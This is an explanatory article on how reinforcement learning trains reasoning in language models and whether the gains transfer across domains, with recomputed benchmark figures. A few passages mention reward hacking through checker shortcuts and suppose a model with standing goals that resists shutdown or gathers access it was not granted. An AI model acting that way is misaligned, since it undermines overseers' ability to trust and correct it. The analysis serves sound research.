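# Cross-domain transfer of reinforcement-learned reasoning in language models

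## How language models are trained to reason, and why transfer raises a question about goals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. It produces an answer by drawing one token after another from these probabilities. Since 2024, developers have made these models far better at hard problems through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Much of the practice material is mathematics and code, but training on mathematics alone sometimes raises and sometimes lowers a model's scores on logic puzzles or science questions. Researchers call this transfer, meaning a change in performance that training causes on a domain (a family of tasks grouped by subject or format) that was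 absent from the training data.

When training raises a model's scores in many domains at once, people may conclude that it has produced a general problem solver, and then that the solver has aims of its own. Whether the second conclusion is justified depends partly on how the training changes the network's internal mechanisms.

### From predicting text to checking answers

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The network processes an enormous body of text, and an optimizer adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, pre-trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, a substantial part of which was mathematics and code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pre-training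 the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 of the 56 days between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, which left about nine days for everything that made it a reasoning model.

A pretrained network can continue almost any text, including a half-finished proof. Guo and colleagues think that because the network has already processed so much reasoning text, it can produce plausible candidate solutions, which gives reinforcement learning something to select from. This is the developers' explanation, not an experimental result, but if it is right, much of what looks like newly acquired reasoning was available before reinforcement learning. "Base model" usually refers to a pretrained network, but more generally it means the model as it stands before whichever training step is under study.

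Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows. Here the developers collect questions with good worked answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token, so the model imitates them. The makers of DeepSeekMath, an earlier DeepSeek model, used 776,000 such examples. Imitation has limits, though. Guo and colleagues point out that human-written solutions often leave out the reflecting and checking that went into them, which means that a model cannot pick up those steps by copying. Ettinger and colleagues ran into a different limit: when they fine-tuned an already fine-tuned Olmo model further on reasoning text from a rival model, Qwen3 32B, its performance dropped. (They got some use out of the same text by pairing each answer with a worse one and training the model to prefer the better of the two, a stage known as preference training.)

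A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. A prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" can elicit one. Writing it helps because the network does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens, using the earlier ones as scratch paper. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reasoning models used about as many of their layers as their base models did, which suggests that the gains come from longer text rather than deeper computation per token. In the Olmo 3 training runs, the chains averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The survey also covers cases in which the written reasoning differs from the internal computation, which is a reason to be cautious about any evidence of a model's aims that comes from reading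 its chain of thought.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tülu 3*. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced it with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions whose completion a program can check. In their 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, but the average over all their benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, so most of the gain was on tasks similar to the training material.

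### One update, step by step

Developers can use several algorithms to update the network based on these rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, recurs throughout research on transfer. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional network, about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward at each point in an answer. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate.

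Suppose the question is a competition problem and the model produces 16 answers, the group size that DeepSeek used for R1. A checking program compares each final answer with the known one and finds 4 right and 12 wrong, so there are four rewards of 1 and twelve of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433 (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75). Each answer then receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

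For a right answer this gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and for a wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The values sum to zero over the group. Because each answer is scored relative to the others in its group, developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than they use with other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

The size of the push depends on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

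| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | If right, without dividing | If wrong, without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.94 | −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.06 | −0.94 |
| 0 or 16 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because no answer in the group scores better than the others. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also do not divide by the standard deviation (the last two columns), because doing so inflates the advantages on questions the model nearly always solves or fails.

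The algorithm then updates the network's parameters. For every token in every answer, it divides the token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It adjusts the parameters to make the total as large as possible, so tokens from right answers become more probable and tokens from wrong ones less. Two limits keep the model from changing too much. The first is a clip on the ratio. If the clip is set at 0.2, for example, then once a right answer's token is 1.2 times as probable as it was, making it more probable no longer increases the objective in that update. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Practice varies on both. In the first reinforcement learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set the clip at 10, which lets the ratio reach 11 before the clip takes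 effect, and the Olmo team dropped the penalty.

The cycle then repeats with fresh answers. DeepSeek trained the R1-Zero variant by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

In the basic version of this procedure, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If a right answer contains a clever substitution, a pointless detour and a final check of the result, all three get +1.73. Over millions of answers, the effects of the detours should tend to cancel out, leaving whatever regularly accompanies success. Some of that will be specific to the subject, like a fact about prime numbers, and some will be general, like the habit of checking. The updates reinforce both, which helps explain why training on mathematics can change a model's performance in other subjects.

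The reward is a number assigned to a piece of text, and its calculation doesn't take the model's goals into account. Training could therefore reinforce a lasting goal only if that goal regularly accompanied right answers. The same calculation allows reward hacking, because an answer that satisfies the checker through a shortcut gets the same reward as an honest one.

### Why mathematics and code came first

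Reinforcement learning on chains of thought became widely known on 12 September 2024 with OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced its o1 model. OpenAI described the training as teaching the model to "refine the strategies it uses". On the 2024 papers of the AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. OpenAI reported that o1 also beat GPT-4o on 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The breadth of these gains can't count as evidence of transfer, because OpenAI compared o1 with a different model instead of o1's own base model and did not list the tasks it had trained on.

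DeepSeek published much more in January 2025. R1-Zero went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on worked examples. Its rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The chains of thought grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages where the model went back over its own work. Guo and colleagues treat this as the emergence of reflection, but a word count is weak evidence about the process that produced the words.

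R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English within a single chain, and its output was hard to read. Its developers describe its performance in writing and open-domain question answering as limited. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of everyday requests, it scored 24.7. The full DeepSeek-R1, which had further rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning that included general material, scored 87.6. Training on checkable problems alone therefore did not make R1-Zero a good general assistant.

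Developers first used reinforcement learning to train reasoning on mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. A model can put its final number in a box for comparison with the known answer, and a computer can run submitted code against test cases. No comparable program exists for essays. A developer can have another neural network score them, but DeepSeek avoided neural scorers for reasoning tasks after observing that they are prone to reward hacking in long training runs. In the final stage of R1's training, it used rewards for general preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. The range of tasks has since widened. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts across mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, with a language model grading the chat answers from 0 to 1.

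Still, much of what people want from these models cannot be checked easily and reliably, so improvement on those tasks has to come from some other kind of training or from transfer. How much transfer contributes is "actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), whose experiments include training models on 48,000 mathematics problems and testing them on coding, knowledge and planning as well.

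### Two readings of transfer

Suppose that a model trained only on mathematics gets better at, say, planning tasks. One reading is that the training has built a single general problem-solving ability. It is a further claim that this ability brings standing objectives with it, meaning aims that the model pursues across unrelated contexts whether or not a prompt asks for them. That claim needs its own argument, because an ability can be general without bringing such aims.

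The competing interpretation is that the model has carried over reusable strategies, such as substituting a result back into the problem, splitting a problem into cases, or working backward from the desired end. On this view, the model applies these strategies to whatever task the prompt sets, and they give it no goal beyond that task.

Some findings already suggest that strategies are what transfers. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) compared two models, both trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, on mathematics benchmarks that neither had trained on. One more often kept a problem's structure intact, for instance by listing all the divisors of a number or respecting the order of constraints, while the other carried out individual steps more reliably. The study concludes that a preference for structural reasoning transfers but that execution still needs practice in the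 domain itself. Hu and colleagues reach a compatible view from research on the networks' internals, in which base models already contain the relevant reasoning behaviours and reinforcement learning mostly affects when they switch on. (Whether RLVR ever adds new reasoning is a separate dispute.) But these findings concern how models solve problems they are given, and a model could have many strategies and also a standing objective.

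Whether a model has learned only strategies or also standing objectives matters for predicting what it will do outside its training. A model trained only on mathematics and code might, for example, be asked to tidy a company's database. If it has learned only strategies, its mistakes should look like misapplied methods, such as searching exhaustively where a quick look would do or fixating on whatever resembles a test to pass. Changing the task or the instructions should change its behaviour, and a developer could learn a lot by checking which strategies it uses and where they fail. If it has standing objectives, the same objectives should influence its behaviour in database work, travel booking and casual conversation alike, perhaps making it reluctant to be switched off or inclined to collect access that the task doesn't require. New instructions might then change its methods but not its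 aim, and good results on the training tasks would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Intermediate readings are possible. The ability might be general but carry no aims, or the strategies might come with a disposition, a tendency that appears in more than one context without involving any aim, such as a habit of exploiting whatever check is in force. Such a disposition could be hard to tell apart from a goal from the outside, at least until someone changes the check and sees whether the behaviour changes with it.

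## How transfer is measured, with one study worked through

Transfer is the difference between a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning. The researcher has to name the base model and give it the same tests as the trained model, which OpenAI did not do when it announced o1. The reinforcement learning data has to come from one domain, because if the model trained on both mathematics and coding, the researcher can't attribute a gain in coding to mathematics. The test domains have to be absent from that data, but they can appear in pre-training, which covers almost everything. The researcher also needs a way to tell whether the model has become better at solving problems or only better at answering in the form that the scoring program expects.

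This last requirement matters because a pretrained network continues text. Given a multiple-choice question, it may work out the right option but never state a letter, then invent a second question. A program that looks for a letter will mark this wrong. RLVR on mathematics rewards an answer only if the checker can find it, so the training also teaches the model to finish, give one answer and stop. That habit can raise its scores on medical questions, planning puzzles and anything else where the base model lost marks for presentation. The improvement is useful, but it isn't evidence of general problem-solving ability or reusable reasoning strategies.

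Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most direct tests of transfer from mathematics in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They audited models that other developers had released and ran a controlled experiment. The experiment meets the first three requirements but does not control for format.

### The audit of released models

Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 openly available reasoning models on twelve benchmarks, sorted into mathematics, other reasoning (science, code, planning and medical exams) and non-reasoning tasks (such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage). They then calculated a Transferability Index for the tuned models, which is the average gain outside mathematics divided by the average gain in mathematics. A positive value means that the other scores also rose on average.

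Huan and colleagues report a negative index on non-reasoning tasks for all nine SFT models in their results, ranging from −3.1 to −166.3. Five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning have a positive index. They conclude that the training method predicts transfer more consistently than model size or family.

However, seven of the nine SFT models began as instruct models, which developers had already trained to follow users' requests, while all six reinforcement-learned models began as plain pretrained models. Instruct models can lose much more because they start with higher scores on tests such as IFEval, which measures instruction-following. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 80.0 on it, and its pretrained counterpart scores 47.4. Reasoning SFT turned the instruct model into OpenThinker2-7B, which scores 47.7, and reinforcement learning turned the pretrained model into SimpleRL-7B, which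 scores 48.4. The final scores are within a point of each other, but the index records a large loss for OpenThinker2-7B and a small gain for SimpleRL-7B.

Some of the audited models were trained on more than mathematics. General-Reasoner, which was trained with reinforcement learning, has the highest index for other reasoning, 262.9, but its developers' dataset of 232,000 examples included chemistry and business questions. Much of that gain may come from direct training on such questions rather than transfer from mathematics.

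### The controlled experiment

The second part avoids both problems. Huan and colleagues started every run from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and used about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RLVR for 140 steps, using GRPO with 16 answers per question and no drift penalty.

The researchers trained two other copies with SFT on the same problems, using worked answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One copy imitated answers from Qwen3-32B's "thinking" mode, which include a long chain of thought, and the other imitated answers from its "non-thinking" mode, which do not. They kept only worked answers that reached the right result, and ran SFT for one and a half passes through the data to match the reinforcement learning run.

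| Benchmark | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RLVR | RLVR gain relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | | |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 | +21% |
| **Other reasoning** | | | | | |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 | +35% |
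| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 | +37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 | +511% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 | +7% |
| **Non-reasoning** | | | | | |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 | +1% |
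| HaluEval (spotting false claims) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 | +14% |

The RLVR model improved on all twelve benchmarks. Both SFT models got worse on all four non-reasoning benchmarks, and on programming, medical exams and OlympiadBench, which is itself a mathematics test.

### Recomputing the Transferability Index

The index starts from the gain on each benchmark relative to the base score:

relative gain = (score after training − base score) / base score

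Huan and colleagues average these gains within each group and then divide:

index = (average relative gain in the other group / average relative gain in mathematics) × 100

For the RLVR model, the gains in the last column of the table average 176% for the four mathematics results, 148% for other reasoning, and 52% for non-reasoning tasks. The index is therefore 148 / 176, or about 84%, for other reasoning, and 52 / 176, or about 29%, for non-reasoning tasks.

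The next table compares the values printed in the July 2025 version of the paper with values calculated from its scores and stated formula. It also gives the index after excluding the benchmark with the lowest base score from each group.

| Index, in % | Printed in the paper | Stated formula (this reference's arithmetic) | Without the lowest-baseline benchmark (this reference's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
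| Other reasoning, RLVR | 79.6 | 83.9 | 15.0 (no ACPBench) |
| Other reasoning, SFT thinking | 68.6 | 85.7 | −0.5 |
| Other reasoning, SFT non-thinking | 741.5 | 741.5 | −24.9 |
| Non-reasoning, RLVR | 29.3 | 29.3 | 4.6 (no CoQA) |
| Non-reasoning, SFT thinking | −41.2 | −41.2 | −37.4 |
| Non-reasoning, SFT non-thinking | −250.2 | −250.3 | −246.7 |

Two of the printed values for other reasoning do not match the stated formula. The RLVR model's average score rose by 20.83 points in other reasoning and 26.18 points in mathematics, and 20.83 / 26.18 is 79.6%. The same calculation for the thinking SFT model gives 15.15 / 22.10, or 68.6%. These two entries therefore appear to be ratios of gains in points, while the other four use relative gains. Under the stated formula, the thinking SFT model instead comes out slightly ahead of the RLVR model.

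The same table lists the RLVR model's average on other reasoning tasks as 60.0. This looks like a misprint, because the four scores average 51.0, and the calculation gives 79.6% only with 51.0.

The larger problem is that a low baseline score turns a small improvement into a large relative gain. ACPBench supplies 87% of the RLVR model's summed relative gains in other reasoning, and CoQA supplies 88% in the non-reasoning group. The other-reasoning index falls from about 84% to about 15% without ACPBench, and the non-reasoning index falls from about 29% to about 5% without CoQA. In an extreme example from the audit, a reinforcement-learned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.2 to 0.7 on CoQA, which counts as a 250% gain. As a result, its non-reasoning index is 76.1, even though two of its other three scores in that group fell.

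Low baselines distort the denominator as well. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 questions each, and those 60 questions account for about 90% of the RLVR model's summed gains in mathematics. The non-thinking SFT model barely improved on AIME, so its denominator is tiny and its index is the highest in the experiment (741.5), even though it made the least progress in mathematics. Conversely, a large denominator can make large losses look small. In the audit, the reinforcement-learned DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 52.1 to 25.5 on HaluEval, but its index is only −6.8 because its AIME scores rose so much. LIMO-32B, an SFT model, has almost the same index (−6.7), although it lost only one to seven points on each non-reasoning benchmark.

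Measuring gains in percentage points avoids most of this. Without ACPBench, the RLVR model gained an average of 9.5 points on the three remaining reasoning benchmarks, while the thinking SFT model gained 0.9 and the non-thinking one lost 0.9. On the non-reasoning benchmarks, excluding CoQA, RLVR gained 4.0 points and the SFT models lost 29.9 and 20.6. RLVR still has an advantage over SFT, but the gains outside mathematics are much smaller than the index suggests.

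### Which gains could be formatting

ACPBench is the clearest case. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and the base model scored 10.7. Random guessing would score higher unless the questions had about ten or more options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.3 before its training. Scores this low are much easier to explain if the scoring program could not find an answer in most of the output than if the models knew little about planning.

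Suppose the program could read only 16.4% of the base model's answers, and 65.4% of those were right. The score would be 0.164 × 65.4, or 10.7. If training made every answer readable and changed nothing else, the score would rise to 65.4, the RLVR model's actual score. The true figures are unknown, but both SFT models scored near 69, which suggests that almost any training on questions with a clear final answer would have had this effect.

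CoQA probably belongs here too. A network that solves 60% of MATH500 should be able to answer more than 10% of questions about a passage it has just processed. Qwen3-14B, the finished product that Qwen's developers built on the same base model, shows how much presentation matters. Huan and colleagues tested it with and without a marker in the prompt that elicits a chain of thought. The parameters are the same in both columns:

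| Qwen3-14B, finished model | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| MC-TACO | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| IFEval | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| HaluEval | 5.5 | 70.7 |

The model's ability to spot false claims doesn't change from one prompt to the next, so the long reasoning text probably breaks the instructions that IFEval checks and interferes with the programs that score the other tests. Scores on these benchmarks can therefore rise or fall by tens of points with no change in what the model knows.

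Some of the RLVR model's other gains are harder to explain this way. Programming is the best candidate for real transfer, because the RLVR model gained 10.9 points there while both SFT models got worse. Code has to pass tests, so a well-formatted answer is not enough, although a base model can still lose marks by failing to separate its code from the surrounding text. The 15.1-point gain on GPQA is more ambiguous. GPQA is multiple-choice, the thinking SFT model gained nearly as much (13.3), and physics and chemistry questions often need calculation, which is close to what the RLVR model had practised. The gains of 2.6 points on medical exams and 0.8 on IFEval are too small to conclude much from a single training run.

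A researcher could separate format from ability in several ways:

- Report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If the share of readable answers jumps while accuracy among them stays level, the gain is mostly formatting. (The comparison is imperfect, since the questions on which the base model gives a readable answer may be the easier ones.)
- Put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt, so that it knows what form the answer should take, and measure the gain from that stronger baseline.
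- Train another copy of the base model by RLVR on sums so easy that it always gets them right, rewarding only answers in the required form. Whatever this copy gains on ACPBench or CoQA owes nothing to better reasoning.
- For the thinking models, remove the chain of thought before scoring the answer.

Huan and colleagues' group has released models from the study. The *Reasoning Transfer* page on Hugging Face lists three, including both SFT versions, so outside researchers can run checks like these without repeating the training.

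### Why RLVR did less damage than SFT

The experiment still supports a narrower conclusion, that RLVR on mathematics damaged the model's other abilities much less than SFT on the same problems did. Formatting explains part of the gap. The thinking SFT model's scores on IFEval and HaluEval (42.3 and 2.3) are close to those of the finished Qwen3-14B in thinking mode, so much of its apparent loss may come from reasoning text that the scorers can't handle. But formatting doesn't fully explain the SFT model's 38.2 on MC-TACO, where the finished model gets 66.1 even in thinking mode, or its decline in programming, where thinking raises the finished model's score to 81.0.

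Huan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. They reduced these states to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. They then measured how far the average position across all layers had moved from its position in the base model. For mathematics questions the distance was 8.5 after RLVR, compared with 19.2 and 21.4 after the two kinds of SFT. For other reasoning it was 3.5, against 6.7 and 10.9.

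The non-reasoning results cast doubt on their view that these small shifts mean RLVR preserves the network's general abilities. On those tasks, the hidden states had shifted by 36.9 in the RLVR model and 38.2 in the thinking SFT model, yet the models' average scores were 53.2 and 21.1. The finished Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode had shifted furthest, by 129.8, and it beat the base model on all four non-reasoning benchmarks. A large shift in hidden states evidently need not be harmful, and the distance between two averages doesn't show whether a change improved or harmed the model.

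The gap is wider in the output probabilities. Huan and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and the base model, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. On MATH500 it was 0.084 for the RLVR model and 0.372 for the non-thinking SFT model. On IFEval the figures were 0.019 and 0.283, so the RLVR model behaved almost exactly like the base model on ordinary instructions.

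They also checked where the base model would have ranked each token in the trained models' outputs among its own candidates. The average token's rank had shifted by 0.98 places for the RLVR model and by 10.6 for the non-thinking SFT model. In one example, the prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first, with nothing before it. The RLVR model wrote an email in which only 14 tokens had changed rank, although it repeated a sentence the prompt had told it to omit. The SFT model began by deliberating about the task, which broke the instruction, and then looped for more than 3,000 tokens without finishing.

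The likely reason is the source of the training text. RLVR trains on the model's own answers (on-policy training), in which nearly every token was already fairly probable. SFT used text from a different model, including some tokens that would have been very improbable for the base model. SFT tries to reduce the negative logarithm of each token's probability, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01. The unfamiliar tokens therefore dominate the updates, and many of them, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", have more to do with the other model's writing style than with mathematics.

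The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning supports this account. It adds further controlled experiments and identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If that is right, the advantage is not specific to reinforcement learning, and rewards are not what protects the model's other abilities.

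It also means that much of what looks like successful transfer is preservation of existing abilities. The RLVR model's IFEval score went from 69.2 to 70.0, which is good compared with a fall to 42.3, but it only shows that training on mathematics did not harm instruction-following. The claim that mathematics training built a general ability requires higher scores in other domains, and here scores rose convincingly only in programming and perhaps science.

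How far SFT falls short may also depend on how long training runs. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that during SFT on long chains of thought, performance in other domains first drops, then recovers and improves, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. Huan and colleagues evaluated SFT after one and a half passes through the data. They also used a learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) 50 times higher for SFT than for RLVR. The two methods' rates aren't directly comparable, but a lower rate for SFT might have done less harm. All of their controlled results come from one base model, though a later replication covers two.

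## Which domains gain from training on mathematics and code

Other groups have run experiments like that of Huan and colleagues on different starting models, and some trained on code, logic puzzles or tables as well as mathematics. Mathematics scores improve with most kinds of training, law scores barely change, and programming scores rise in some studies and fall in others. The reported gains are less consistent than we would expect if RLVR built a single general ability, since training in any one of these domains should then improve most of the others.

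### A survey of released models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared existing reinforcement-learned models with their base models. From 466 candidates on Hugging Face, they kept 18 whose reinforcement learning data was public. They ran each model and its base on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code, and five "knowledge-intensive" ones covering law, finance, medicine and checking statements against tables. On average, a trained model's accuracy was 2.87 points higher than its base model's on benchmarks from its training domain and 3.19 points lower on the rest.

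The in-domain figure depends on two models, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, which trained on programming tasks and gained 30.1 and 25.0 points. The other 16 models average −0.2, and eight of the 18 got worse in the domain they had trained on. Much of the two large gains probably comes from formatting. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the 7-billion base model scored 0.5% and the trained model 76.8%. The base is a Qwen model built for programming, so its 0.5%, like the low ACPBench scores that Huan and colleagues recorded, probably reflects unreadable output.

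Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of problems, so the largest ones dominate the out-of-domain figure. For the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, they report an out-of-domain fall of 23.3 points, although scores rose on six of the nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including grade-school word problems (11.4% to 80.1%). With equal weights, the average change across the nine is a gain of 14.1 points. Most of the difference comes from LegalBench, a collection of legal questions on which the model fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. LegalBench must carry more than 40% of the weight to produce the published figure.

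Some of the losses look like formatting problems too. Skywork-o1, which was trained on mathematics and code, dropped from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of whether a table supports a statement, where random guessing would score about 50%. Twelve of the 18 models lost accuracy outside their domain, but a survey like this can't separate a loss of ability from a failure to present answers correctly, and many of the models had trained on several domains at once.

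### Between mathematics and code

Hu and colleagues trained three models, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge questions, with 40,000 problems each and otherwise identical settings. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Before the experiment, it already wrote long chains of thought and scored 84.2% on MATH500. The study therefore measures what more reinforcement learning adds to a model that already reasons. Huan and colleagues started from a plain pretrained model, so their results also include the effect of first learning to reason this way.

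The mathematics model got better at programming. It gained 3.7 points on HumanEval (which asks for short Python functions), 4.0 on MBPP and 2.8 on LiveCodeBench, with an unweighted average gain of 1.8 across all seven code benchmarks. The code model lost an average of 1.1 points on mathematics. Its score fell by 4.7 on grade-school word problems but rose by 1.7 on AIME.

Hu and colleagues describe transfer between mathematics and code as mutual, but they base this on the survey, where models trained only on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics. That average includes the 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model, whose score on word problems jumped. The controlled runs support only transfer from mathematics to code, which the researchers attribute to mathematical reasoning being more basic.

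Even that direction is uncertain. Hu and colleagues also trained on mathematics for longer, saving checkpoints along the way. After one pass through the data, this run should resemble the original, since the method and starting model were the same. But it scored 72.6% on MATH500, compared with 87.1% for the original, and 61.0% on HumanEval, compared with 68.9%. The untrained model scored 65.2% on HumanEval, so training on mathematics raised the score in one run and lowered it in the other. Either the runs diverged or the evaluation settings changed between them. The paper marks differences of one or two points as statistically significant, but its test doesn't account for variation between training runs.

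Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that training on mathematics lowered programming scores. They trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or puzzles. The mathematics data combined 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, which draws on mathematics competitions, with 10,000 Countdown problems, in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. After training on both, the base model's average on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP fell from 67.5 to 64.2, and the instruct model's fell from 72.9 to 67.4. Training on Countdown alone lowered the base model's average to 29.6.

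Training seems to have changed more than programming ability. After training on DeepScaleR alone, the pretrained network's score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval but fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP. Both benchmarks ask for short Python programs, so a change in skill should move both scores in the same direction. However, Li and colleagues put three solved examples in the MBPP prompts and none in the HumanEval prompts.

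In another of their experiments, they trained the instruct model on logic puzzles using a single prompt template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. On MATH500, the trained model scored 73.2 with that template, 3.2 with no template, and 1.8 with Qwen's own template. The parameters were identical in all three tests, so a study that trains with one template and tests with another could report a collapse in mathematical performance that is mostly due to the change of template.

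Li and colleagues found no clear benefit in the other direction either, from code to mathematics. After training on code, the pretrained model lost 3.3 points on their three mathematics tests and the instruct model gained 1.5. They found that the training had made the pretrained model's answers so rigid in form that the scorer often couldn't extract them on non-coding tasks.

### Law, finance and medicine

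In the runs by Hu and colleagues that began from the distilled Qwen model, the LegalBench score stayed within 0.6 points of its starting value of 58.6%, whatever the model trained on. The score on FinBench, a set of financial questions, fell from 52.0% to 44.7% after training on mathematics and to 47.2% after code. Results in medicine were mixed: scores on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, rose by 2.0 points after mathematics and 4.6 after code, while scores on MedQA, which tests medical knowledge, fell by 2.8 and 3.9.

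Training on knowledge questions did not help with knowledge benchmarks. FinBench fell further, to 41.4%, and the five benchmarks lost an average of 2.8 points. The average reward on the practice questions rose by 71%, compared with 10% for mathematics and 22% for code, but this improvement did not carry over to other questions in nominally the same domain. The model gained 1.7 points in mathematics.

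Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by the structure of the reasoning. Mathematics and code proceed by definite steps, they argue, while legal or financial questions call for interpretation and vary more among themselves. To test this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of the solutions as planning, executing, verifying and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains with the Jeffreys divergence:

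divergence = sum over step types of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Here p and q are the shares of a given step type in the two domains, so domains with the same mix of step types have a divergence of zero. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge tasks.

Their account predicts this order, but another of their figures is hard to reconcile with it. Pairs of knowledge benchmarks differed by 0.19 on average, about as much as mathematics differs from code. If a similar mix of steps were enough for transfer, training on knowledge questions should have helped with knowledge benchmarks. Missing facts may matter more than the mix of steps, because RLVR on the model's own answers can't supply a legal rule or a drug interaction that the model never learned.

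In a variant of the experiment, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on the same mathematics problems. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 outside it. The gain outside mathematics was small but statistically significant by their test. But MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5% while MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%, the reverse of the Qwen results. The model cannot have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so it must have become better at using or presenting knowledge it already had.

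### Science, logic and tables

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of training domains. It introduces Guru, a collection of 92,000 automatically checked problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tabular reasoning. The logic problems include "zebra" puzzles, in which the model works out from clues who owns what. In the simulation problems, the model predicts a program's output, or the input that produced it, without running the code. The tabular problems require calculations from one or more tables.

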